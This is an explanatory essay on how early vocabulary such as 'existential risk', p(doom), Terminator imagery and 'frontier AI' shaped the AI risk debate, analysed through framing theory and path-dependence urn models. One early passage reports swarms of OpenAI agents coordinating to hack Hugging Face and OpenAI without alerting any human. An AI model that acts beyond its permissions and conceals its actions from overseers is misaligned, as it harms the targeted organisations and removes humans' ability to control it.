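# How early words and images shaped the debate on AI risk

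## The words at issue and what it means to say they stuck

The debate on AI risk is about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do now, the harm they might do later, and what companies and governments should do about both. It ranges from wrongful arrests and lost jobs to human extinction. Until the early 2020s, few people wrote about extinction, and they did so mostly for one another, in small journals and on blogs. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within months, newspapers and heads of government were discussing extinction too, often in words that had been around for years.

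Five pieces of that vocabulary matter most. "Existential risk" is a philosopher's term for threats to the whole human future. "Doom" is insiders' slang, and p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The *Terminator* films supplied pictures of a murderous robot. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The fifth is the habit of sorting AI's dangers into future catastrophe and present harm, as though each belonged to a different camp.

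By the end of 2023 this vocabulary had reached the US Senate. On the morning of 6 December, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened a forum of experts. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) he said it was about the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios". According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), which relied on people in the room, he started by asking all the participants for their p(doom), an expression that had probably first appeared fourteen years earlier in a comment on the blog LessWrong. One participant called it "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) he turned to the division between present and future, and warned of "both immediate and long-term risks". The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which ran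 the forums, kept "potential doomsday scenarios" in the policy roadmap it wrote afterwards.

### What a frame is

A frame is a choice of words or images that makes some features of an issue prominent and so suggests what the problem is and who should solve it. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that framing involves selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, but need not do all four in a particular text. Entman's example was American news of the Cold War, in which journalists presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression and favoured US support for the other side.

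An incident from the summer of 2026 can serve as the AI example. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human.

Calling this a product defect implies that the cause lies in the company's design and testing, and that the moral fault is carelessness. The remedies would then be standards, inspections, and liability in court, as they are for cars and medicines.

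When an AI system that hacks is called a security threat, people focus on the hacking and worry about who else might get hold of such a tool. Restricted access and better-defended networks then look like the answer, and the people in charge are likely to come from a security agency.

If the incident is described as a danger to the species, the damage to Hugging Face matters little. The main concern is that machines took a course of action without telling anyone, and that more capable machines might do so when nobody can stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had brought this view to Schumer's forum. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems, and that the playbook of the last fifty years would be inadequate.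 The remedy that goes with this description is to slow or stop AI development, probably by treaty.

All of these descriptions fit the same facts, but a writer who picks one also picks, perhaps without noticing, whose job it is to act.

Wording can greatly change people's choices, at least in a laboratory. Entman relied on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent preferred the certain loss of 400.

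But each of those wordings was presented without anyone arguing for the other, whereas AI risk has had rival descriptions in print throughout. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas. A count of how often newspapers print "existential risk" is therefore good evidence of the language newspapers use, but only indirect evidence of public opinion.

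Some frames are also more firmly fixed than others. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They judged that the picture of AI as humanlike science-fiction technology, the legacy of films such as *The Terminator*, may be too deeply embedded to remove. They found hardly any agreement on what a chatbot is, with interviewees describing assistants, a "proto-entity", and an invisible friend. They acknowledge that the study maps frames and does not measure how any of them affected the course of AI development.

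### Path dependence and lock-in

Entman also cited the sociologist William Gamson, who had observed that a frame can have great social power when a term such as "affirmative action" carries it. Once a term is widely accepted, Entman added, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood at all. That risk discourages speakers from switching terms, and economists have a vocabulary for choices that persist because switching is costly.

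A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, so small early differences can have lasting effects. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates this with railway track. The rails lie 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's routes, although engineers have usually favoured a wider gap. The width comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had gained his experience. He kept it when he built the first modern railways. Later companies copied the lines they had to connect with, and every new line at that width gave the next builder another reason to choose it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that each use of an option makes the next use more likely or more rewarding.

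Lock-in occurs when a choice persists because switching is costly, even though many users would prefer an available alternative. For example, a railway that wanted a wider track would have to rebuild its own and then persuade its neighbours to rebuild theirs. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a formal model to show that chance events can tie an economy to a technology that is not the most efficient. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens often in practice, arguing that people with some foresight and a way to coordinate will abandon a bad choice whenever the benefits of switching outweigh the costs.

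A word is easier to replace than a railway. Anyone can coin a synonym, but it is harder to get others to use it and to rewrite the laws, grant programmes and job titles that contain the old term. Saying that a word "stuck" can therefore mean different things. People may still use a term after twenty years because it names something they need to name and nobody has found a better one, in which case it survived on merit. Or they may use it because it came first, and would now be using another term if that one had come first, which is path dependence. It is lock-in only if many of them want a different word and cannot get it adopted. These cases look much the same from outside because people keep using the word in all of them.

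### Where the five framings came from

The vocabulary has no single origin. In *Existential Risks* (2002, first version 2001), Bostrom defined existential risks as outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His list of hazards included badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war, engineered viruses and runaway nanotechnology. He presented the term as his own, writing of "what I call" existential risks in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology. *The Terminator*, which was in cinemas in 1984, came from outside the AI risk debate.

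| Framing | What it means | Who first used it or made it prominent | When it reached newspapers and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk" (x-risk) | A risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential | Nick Bostrom, philosopher, 2001–2002 | In wide newspaper use about AI by 2023; Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, applied it to AI |
| *Terminator* pictures | AI as a humanlike machine that turns on people | The film's makers, 1984 | In popular culture from 1984; Anthis and colleagues found the film in tweets about AI from 2018–2023; not a term of policy |
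| "Doom", "p(doom)", "doomer" | Catastrophe on the scale of extinction; a person's stated probability of it; a usually hostile label for someone who thinks it likely | Commenters on LessWrong; probably Tim Tyler, May 2009, for p(doom) | Newspapers and magazines from mid-2023; US Senate forum, December 2023 |
| "Frontier AI" | The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; legal definitions vary | AI companies and policy researchers, by 2023 | UK government, for its AI Safety Summit of November 2023; US state statutes from 2025 |
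| Future catastrophe against present harm | A division of AI's dangers into extinction or loss of control on one side, and discrimination, surveillance and job loss on the other | No single author; prominent in critics' replies to the 2023 summit | Newspapers by 2023; Schumer's closing statement, December 2023 |

The dates of first use are spread over almost forty years, while the dates in the last column cluster in 2023, so chronology alone is a poor guide to influence. "Existential risk" had been in use for two decades and "frontier AI" had hardly been used, yet British officials used both in the same year. A long head start may have helped the older term, but we can't tell from the table whether it did.

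### The people who use them

Six groups recur in the history of these words.

- The early writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain, include Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded both MIRI and LessWrong.
- AI safety researchers work in a field that grew largely out of concern about loss of control and catastrophe, often with money from effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good over the long term.
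- AI ethics researchers, such as Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, work in a field that grew largely out of concern about fairness, accountability and present harms.
- AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems, and some of their leaders also issue warnings about them.
- Governments decide which of these dangers get an office, a budget or a law, and so which words become official.
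- Opponents of regulation range from "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, to American nationalists who fear that rules would let China win.

The groups overlap, and members of each disagree among themselves. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide reports that the chief executives of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown. It also lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the founders of a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation. The guide adds categories for people who fit none of the six, including a populist right worried about jobs and child safety, and a school that regards AI as "normal technology". It also notes that other factions call effective altruists "doomers", usually to belittle them.

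### Two complaints about the founders

Critics of the AI safety field say that its founders imposed their own concerns on everyone. Shazeda Ahmed made this case in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), two weeks after the UK summit. She began with people who had lost state benefits through an AI system's error and refugees who had lost asylum claims through a bad machine translation, and objected that the summit's idea of safety left them out. The "epistemic monoculture" of her title is a field in which one way of thinking has crowded out the rest. Some AI ethics researchers also argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, a claim one may call the distraction hypothesis.

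Some advocates of strong action on AI have nearly the opposite complaint. They think the founders' warning was sound, but that its style gave sensible people a reason to stop listening. They say the problem was the talk of doom, the science-fiction scenarios and the percentages given without an agreed definition of the event. An AI professional identified as Sergio described this reaction when Anthis and colleagues interviewed him in 2023, saying that at "catastrophic" or any other big-sounding word, "I switch off completely".

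On the critics' account, the founders' words worked too well, especially on officials and funders, while on the advocates' account they worked badly on the public or on colleagues who might have been allies. Both could be right about different audiences, but both could also be wrong, because they assume without proof that the early choice of words made the difference. Officials may have taken up this vocabulary in 2023 because the new chatbots alarmed them, and they might have worried about the same things under any name. Settling the matter would require rerunning the debate with a duller term in place of "existential risk". Since that is impossible, the available evidence comes from the histories of the separate words, experiments that give people different wordings, studies of who cites and funds whom, and the record of those who tried to change the terms.

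## How an early choice of words can become hard to undo

### The urn

The simplest model of an early accident with lasting effects is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) used the urn to show fellow political scientists how increasing returns work.

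Red's share of the balls is also the chance that the next ball is red. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so red's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The next draw is either red, with probability 2/3, which raises the share to 3/4, or blue, with probability 1/3, which returns it to 1/2. Red's expected share after that draw is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. More generally, if r of the n balls are red, red's expected share after the next draw is (r/n) × (r+1)/(n+1) + ((n−r)/n) × r/(n+1), which simplifies to r/n. The best forecast of red's share in the distant future is therefore its current share.

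This makes early draws affect the outcome far more than late ones. The first draw moves the forecast by about 17 percentage points. A red draw from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue balls leaves 51 red out of 101, which moves the forecast by about half a point. A red first draw gives red a 75 percent chance of ending up with more than half the balls, compared with about 54 percent after a red draw from the urn of 50 and 50.

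Each run settles at a stable ratio, but that ratio can be anything, and Pierson says a hundred runs would probably give a hundred different results. In four runs out of five, the less common colour still ends up with at least a tenth of the balls.

For one colour to take nearly all the draws, a lead has to raise its chances more steeply. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count. A lead of 2 to 1 then gives red a 4/5 chance of the next draw instead of 2/3. At 3 to 1 the chance is 9/10, and at 4 to 1 it is 16/17. If the first ball drawn is red, it is more likely than not that every later one will be red too. One colour eventually takes nearly all the draws, and the first few usually determine which.

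If vocabulary worked like the ordinary urn, several terms would stay in use in steady proportions. Only one term would eventually remain if it worked like the squared urn, and people would probably find reasons to believe that term had always been the right one.

### From balls to words

In the urn model, a draw stands for a writer picking a term, and the extra ball stands for whatever the writer leaves behind that makes the next person more likely to pick the same term.

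An early choice of words can become hard to undo partly because people come to share an understanding of it. Someone who writes "existential risk" for readers who know the phrase can skip a paragraph of explanation. *The structure of invention* (2007) describes how one of several practices in a community of practitioners gains adherents, partly through random events, and other members then find it advantageous to conform. The economist Paul David pointed out in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) that common experience gives people expectations that fit together, which lets them coordinate without central direction.

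Search and citation help keep established terms in use. A student who searches a database for a known term finds and cites the works that use it, but misses papers that make the same point in other words. Reference lists also repeat the wording of titles. The social scientist Scott Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that Brian Arthur's 1989 article on lock-in has been cited more than 13,000 times. Because the article has "lock-in" in its title, nearly all of those citations repeat the term.

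Organisations that have a term in their names and job titles can last a long time. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of very large American voluntary associations, most of which had at some point enrolled over 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above her threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when she counted. David compared the codes that organisations rely on to durable capital assets, which suggests that retraining staff in a new vocabulary is a bit like replacing machinery. Legal definitions are even harder to change, because companies have to use a statute's term in their filings, whatever they call the thing internally.

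### Arthur's competing technologies

Unlike balls in an urn, people have preferences, and they may stick with a favourite word even when a rival is more common. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a forerunner of the 1989 article, added preferences to the model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. An adopter's benefit from a technology is a fixed amount that reflects taste, plus a further amount for every earlier adopter of that technology.

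To apply the arithmetic to words instead of technologies, suppose philosophers value term A at 10 and term B at 6, engineers value A at 6 and B at 10, and each previous user adds 1 to a term's value. A philosopher will then use A unless B is more than four users ahead. While the gap is small, everyone uses the term they prefer, and the lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives next, like a running tally of coin tosses. Eventually one term gets five users ahead (on average after 25 arrivals). From then on, even people who dislike that term choose it, and the gap grows with every newcomer. A small added incentive to use the losing term no longer has any effect.

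Early accidents have lasting effects in this model only because each adoption makes a technology more attractive to later adopters. If each adoption made it less attractive, as when demand for a popular method raises the price of its inputs, newcomers would keep choosing whichever technology was behind. The technologies would end up with equal shares regardless of the order in which people arrived.

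Arthur mentions the direction of clock hands, a case close to language because neither option is obviously better. The hands of some early clocks, including one in Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise, but this convention disappeared after about 1550.

He adds two qualifications that matter for words. First, the payoff from adopting a convention depends on how many people will use it later as well as how many use it already. People therefore have to guess, and a guess based on very little can come true because everybody acts on it. Second, if the gains from wider use run out, both options can survive. That probably describes many synonyms. Once most readers know a term, another thousand uses hardly make it easier to understand, and a writer who prefers "catastrophic risk" loses little by using that term.

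### Why politics is prone to this

Pierson took from Arthur's later work a list of conditions that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and the need to bet on the option that others will pick. He then gave four reasons to expect increasing returns in politics.

Political action is mostly collective, and what people get from it depends on what others do. Backing a losing party or coalition can leave them worse off, so they join the one they expect others to join. A campaigner who wants a treaty on AI has a similar reason to use the word that potential allies use.

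Politics also has many institutions whose rules bind people who never agreed to them. Unlike a dissatisfied customer, who can shop elsewhere, a company that dislikes a law's definitions can't easily opt out of the law.

People who hold office can also use their authority to change the rules in their own favour, so a slight early advantage can become a large one. Pierson regards this as a source of path dependence separate from those on Arthur's list.

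Pierson's last reason is that politics is complicated and hard to observe. It has no equivalent of prices, and it is often unclear whether a policy worked or which part of it failed. People cope by fitting new information into "mental maps" they already have. They tend to keep what confirms the map and filter out what doesn't, and groups come to share the same map. This part of his argument comes closest to a theory of frames. It should apply especially to extinction from AI, since nobody can check a forecast of it against past cases.

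Political systems are also poor at correcting an early choice of words. Politicians focus on the next election, and rules are often hard to change because the people who wrote them wanted to bind their successors. An official who renames a programme has to deal with the trouble now, while any benefit will probably go to whoever holds the job later.

Pierson allows for an exception in a footnote. The British government enacted a shift to the metric system, which separate private decisions would have found difficult or impossible to achieve. This worked because the cost of switching was fairly low and the main problem was getting everyone to switch at once. Pierson warns against making too much of the example, but changing a word seems more like switching to metric than like relaying a railway. If so, a government has a better chance of getting a new term adopted than a group of researchers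 does.

### What early events can and cannot decide

Page complained that "path dependence" had become a trendy way of saying that history matters. In *Path Dependence* (2006), he used a set of urn models to distinguish claims that others had treated as the same.

Page distinguishes between affecting the next step and affecting the final result. In one of his urns, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. A red draw makes blue more likely next time, so every draw depends on the earlier ones, yet the shares always return to half and half. Page suggests that the settlement of the American West may have been similar. Where people moved in 1852 depended on where others had gone in 1849, but settlers would have reached California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. Similarly, a newspaper's wording in April 2023 may have influenced its rivals in May without affecting the words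 they use now.

Page also denies that the Pólya urn is path dependent in the strict sense. The odds of the next draw depend on how many balls of each colour have come up, but not on their order. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a 1 in 20 chance. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order matters too. The urn still fits the looser, more common usage, because the first draw changes the odds of all the later ones.

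Saying that the first writers on AI risk had special influence implies that an early use of a term counts for more than a later one, even when two terms are used equally often overall. Two of Page's urn models give early draws this extra weight. In his Burden of History Process, the first ball drawn determines the colour of about half the balls ever added, and the second determines about a quarter. In his Founder Process, the first draw determines all later ones, because the other ball is then permanently removed from the urn. A term might resemble the Burden of History Process if everyone quotes its original definition, but it would resemble neither process if each new group of users redefines it.

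Page's most surprising result is that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for chance to decide the long-run outcome.

To show that they aren't necessary, he uses balls of four colours. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Every draw makes its own colour less likely next time, but red and maroon together behave like one colour of a Pólya urn, so which pair gets ahead still depends on luck. Words can also help related words catch on. For example, "doomer" would hardly have made sense to people who didn't know the word "doom".

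Increasing returns aren't sufficient either, because one option's returns may be so much stronger than its rival's that it wins every time. Page's example is the early car industry. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars initially outsold petrol ones. But petrol was easier to get to farms, and most Americans lived in the countryside. Page thinks that if history ran a million times, the petrol engine would probably win nearly every time. Arthur had reached almost the opposite conclusion about petrol's victory over steam. He thought that one or two petrol designs had been temporarily better between 1896 and 1898, and that this small lead could not then be overcome. Neither view can be tested by rerunning the 1890s, and claims about the effects of early word choices can't be tested that way either.

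Page thinks the real cause of path dependence is often that one choice shuts out another. He imagines a door-to-door salesman who offers either a QWERTY typewriter or one with a different keyboard, chosen at random. If a sale only makes that model more useful to others, everybody eventually buys both, whatever the order of the visits. If a sale also makes the rival model less useful, the order can determine which typewriters each person ends up with.

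A word is most likely to become locked in where there is room for only one. Most writing has room for several, so an author can use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" in the same paragraph. But a summit has one title, and a statute usually has one defined term for the systems it covers.

### The case against calling it a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) question lock-in by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life. In the second, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people fail to adopt a better, feasible alternative that was known then or is known now. They consider only the third kind inefficient, and they think it is rare.

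They test the idea on a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article. The first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, while the first to adopt B gets 4. B improves faster, and on one reading of the numbers it is better for everyone once there are more than thirty adopters. Arthur concluded that people would choose A one after another and never find out that B was better. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if adopters know these payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B. If only a few people know, one of them can buy the rights to B, subsidise the first customers and make a profit on the later ones.

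Their real example is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975, and the rival VHS format reached American shops more than two years later. VHS tapes ran longer, which mattered to customers. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, despite Betamax's head start. They also dispute David's well-known claim that typists remain stuck with an inferior keyboard, and were still doing so in 2013.

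This is a good reply for video recorders, but parts of it don't apply to language. Nobody can own the rights to a better synonym for "existential risk", so nobody can lose money on its first users and recover the loss from later ones. Pierson raised a similar objection about institutions, since no one can patent a constitution. Liebowitz and Margolis concede in the abstract of their encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence* (1998), that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

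However, companies, campaigners and governments can promote a term deliberately, so a term that becomes hard to undo may not have caught on by accident. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, gives a similar example from railways, quoting a review of Douglas Puffert's book on railway gauges as saying that people in the industry understood the feedback and tried to use it to lock in the gauge they preferred.

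Given this objection, it is also fair to ask anyone who thinks the founders of the AI risk debate chose their words badly to name a better term, show that people could have adopted it at the time, and explain how anyone could have known it was better. If a phrase from 2002 turned out to put off voters in 2023, that is regrettable, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen it.

### What readers forget and records keep

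The experiment with the 600 patients showed that wording can change a choice at the moment people make it, but lock-in requires an effect that lasts for years. Page's Forgetting Process helps explain the difference. As in a Pólya urn, each draw adds a ball of the same colour, but that ball is removed after a fixed number of rounds. The Ergodic Theorem then applies. Under this theorem, a process that has a finite number of possible states, follows fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other has only one long-run pattern, regardless of early luck.

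If readers' opinions worked like this, the first article someone read about AI would stop mattering once they had read enough others. Pierson's mental maps suggest that some first impressions last longer, because people judge later articles by earlier ones. But an early term can survive even if every reader forgets where they first saw it, because databases, charters and statutes still use it. A frame may therefore stop influencing people while the term associated with it stays in official use, so a term's survival is poor evidence that it still influences anyone.

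### Four tests for lock-in

A claim that a word is locked in makes four separate assertions, and each of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Rival wordings existed early. An urn that holds only red balls will produce red every time, without any luck. There must have been another term that people could have adopted, and it should appear in documents from the period. A substitute that someone thought of twenty years later doesn't count.

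2. Chance or timing, not merit, chose between them. This is the hardest to establish, as the disagreement over petrol engines shows. Separate communities can serve as a rough substitute for rerunning history. VHS won in America, Europe and Japan, which Liebowitz and Margolis take as a sign that customers really preferred it. If several fields or countries had settled on different words for the same danger, that would point towards chance.

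3. Use bred further use. A word can be common for years without any feedback, just as an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones will keep producing mostly red even if nobody ever adds a ball. Better evidence would be writers who took up a term because a funder, a database or a law already used it, especially if they had preferred another.

4. Informed users tried to change the wording and failed. If nobody objects to a term, its survival is the harmless kind of path dependence, like the parting in someone's hair. This test is easier to pass than the standard that Liebowitz and Margolis set, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that the new term was better or worth the trouble of switching. Most people may have heard the alternative and liked the old word more. But if a modest effort was enough to replace a term, it was never locked in, however long it had lasted.

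## "Existential risk": how the definition set the scope of the debate

The term "existential risk" came with a written definition, so readers can check which dangers Bostrom had in mind. He published it in March 2002, while at Yale, after presenting an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. Others have since restated, shortened and attacked the definition, and some of their changes affect which AI dangers count as existential risks.

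### The definition, clause by clause

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly they affect each one. His examples of endurable risks were the theft of a car, a recession in one country and, at the global scale, the thinning of the ozone layer. A fatal car crash and genocide are terminal for their victims but not global. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so his definition covers only the end of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

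The word "permanently" excludes any disaster from which humanity could recover. A world war with conventional weapons, a decade-long Nazi-style regime and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan therefore fall outside the category. Bostrom added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. But he also wrote that the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and ranks violence on a planetary scale lower. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI-run cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a year would be an existential disaster only if civilisation never recovered.

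In Bostrom's paper, something can count as a risk even if it later proves impossible. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It couldn't have, but Bostrom counted the first test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. By this definition, someone can call AI an existential risk without showing that it could really kill everyone, as long as present knowledge leaves some chance of it. Bostrom put the combined chance of all existential disasters at no less than 25 percent.

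The definition singles out disasters in which the future itself is lost, though it doesn't set the value of a future life. This distinction matters enormously to anyone who counts future people. If one catastrophe killed 99 percent of the eight billion people alive and the survivors rebuilt, a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill only 80 million more. But if a trillion people would later be born in the rebuilt world, which would take less than 8,000 years at today's birth rate, the loss of life in the second catastrophe would be about 127 times as large, counting the people who would never be born. For someone who counts only people already alive, the second catastrophe would be about 1 percent worse.

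Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He was also willing to accept drastic remedies. In one example, a country refuses to join controls on nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and pressure on it fails. A preemptive strike would then be "a responsibility that must not be abrogated".

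The clause about potential is harder to apply, because people disagree about what humanity's potential is. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes.

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", a condition far beyond present human limits.
- In a shriek, they reach it, but only in a form that realises a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
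- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

A badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of these classes. It would cause a bang if it turned the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a maths problem, and a shriek if it took over and imposed the wrong goals on a posthuman world.

This scheme will seem natural to anyone who thinks people ought to become posthuman, but others may find it strange. It counts even the next million years of peace and good health as an existential disaster if the technology needed for posthumanity proves too difficult to build. Bostrom called this outcome technological arrest and classed it as a crunch.

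Bostrom saw part of the difficulty himself. He wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, and he left that question open. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now living, an eighty-year delay in reaching posthumanity would be a shriek, since nearly all of them would die first. The same delay would hardly matter to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

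### Later versions and a rival term

Bostrom revised the definition in 2013. The new version, quoted by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), refers to "premature extinction" and to the destruction of life's "potential for desirable future development". "Premature" makes an exception for a natural end, as the 2002 paper already had for a civilisation that finally exhausts the resources within its reach. "Desirable" is the bigger change. It had previously appeared only in the description of shrieks, but now every claim about lost potential openly involves a judgment about which futures are good.

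Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined existential risk in terms of humanity instead of Earth-originating intelligent life. In Kasirzadeh's summary of his 2020 definition, existential risks are potential outcomes that would mean human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The difference would matter if AI systems replaced people and built a rich civilisation of their own. By Ord's wording that would be a catastrophe, since humanity would be extinct. On a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived, and whether the outcome was a catastrophe would depend on whether the machines' civilisation was desirable. But Bostrom wasn't strict about this distinction, and in the sentence after his 2002 definition he described an existential risk as one that imperils humankind as a whole.

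The main rival term is "global catastrophic risk", which usually means a risk of severe damage around the world, whether or not humanity could recover. Similar wording predates Bostrom's paper. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, from September 2000, considered the risks of running a particle collider called RHIC and argued for stricter limits on global catastrophes than the one-in-a-million bound in nuclear waste guidelines.

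The wordings agree about an AI that kills everyone, but they differ in other cases.

| Outcome | Existential disaster (2002 definition)? | Human extinction? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional world war | No | No | Yes |
| A nuclear war after which survivors rebuild | No | No | Yes |
| A brutal world dictatorship that never ends | Yes | No | Yes |
| A peaceful world that never reaches posthumanity | Yes | No | No |
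| An AI system kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### From lost potential to extinction

In 2023, often only the first half of the definition, extinction, reached heads of government. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI experts and public figures. As Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, it urged world leaders to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, later repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, identifies the speech as her State of the Union address of 13 September.

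The speech came less than four months after the statement and used its wording, so the phrase almost certainly came from there. The speech can't show whether she would have ignored the danger without that phrase.

"Extinction" has the advantage over Bostrom's full definition that people can understand it and want to avoid it without a theory of humanity's potential, so those who disagree about the ideal future can sign the same sentence. But it excludes a permanent dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance, which Bostrom's definition includes. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also mixes two of Bostrom's categories, since humanity could recover from most pandemics and some nuclear wars.

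Researchers narrowed the term too, though less consistently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls in one passage for cutting "existential risks" to a negligible level, such as under 0.001 percent per century, because extinction is forever. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much existential risk a benevolent social planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Its example of such a risk is human extinction, but it then describes AI doom as extinction "or other catastrophic outcomes". Read literally, that phrase includes disasters from which humanity could recover, which Bostrom had deliberately excluded.

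### Whose idea of a good future?

The best-known attack on the definition came from two researchers in the field: Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm.

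In the 2024 version of the essay, Cremer and Kemp object that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. They say it defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value rather than as human extinction. What counts as value then depends on three views: utilitarianism (that people should maximise total wellbeing), transhumanism (that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits) and longtermism (that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in moral decisions). Cremer and Kemp say that most people do not share these values. They consider it undemocratic for a field concerned with humanity as a whole to rely on them, especially as the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

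Bostrom's 2002 paper gives Cremer and Kemp plenty of support. Only a transhumanist would be likely to list the failure to become posthuman among the worst things that could happen. Bostrom also favored getting superintelligence early because it could help reduce other dangers, an argument that would suit a company that wants to build it quickly. The preemptive strike illustrates another problem Cremer and Kemp raised, that exceptional measures against catastrophe bring dangers of their own.

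The field's history supports Cremer and Kemp's account of its origins, but less clearly their account of what it later became. Beard and Torres (2020), in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, trace worries about human extinction back to the 19th century, but they say the field itself emerged only after existential risk was formally defined. They describe its first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The second grew out of longtermism and had close ties to effective altruism, and the third came from contact with other subjects, including disaster studies. If they are right, some researchers had moved away from the founding outlook before Cremer and Kemp complained that it was dominant.

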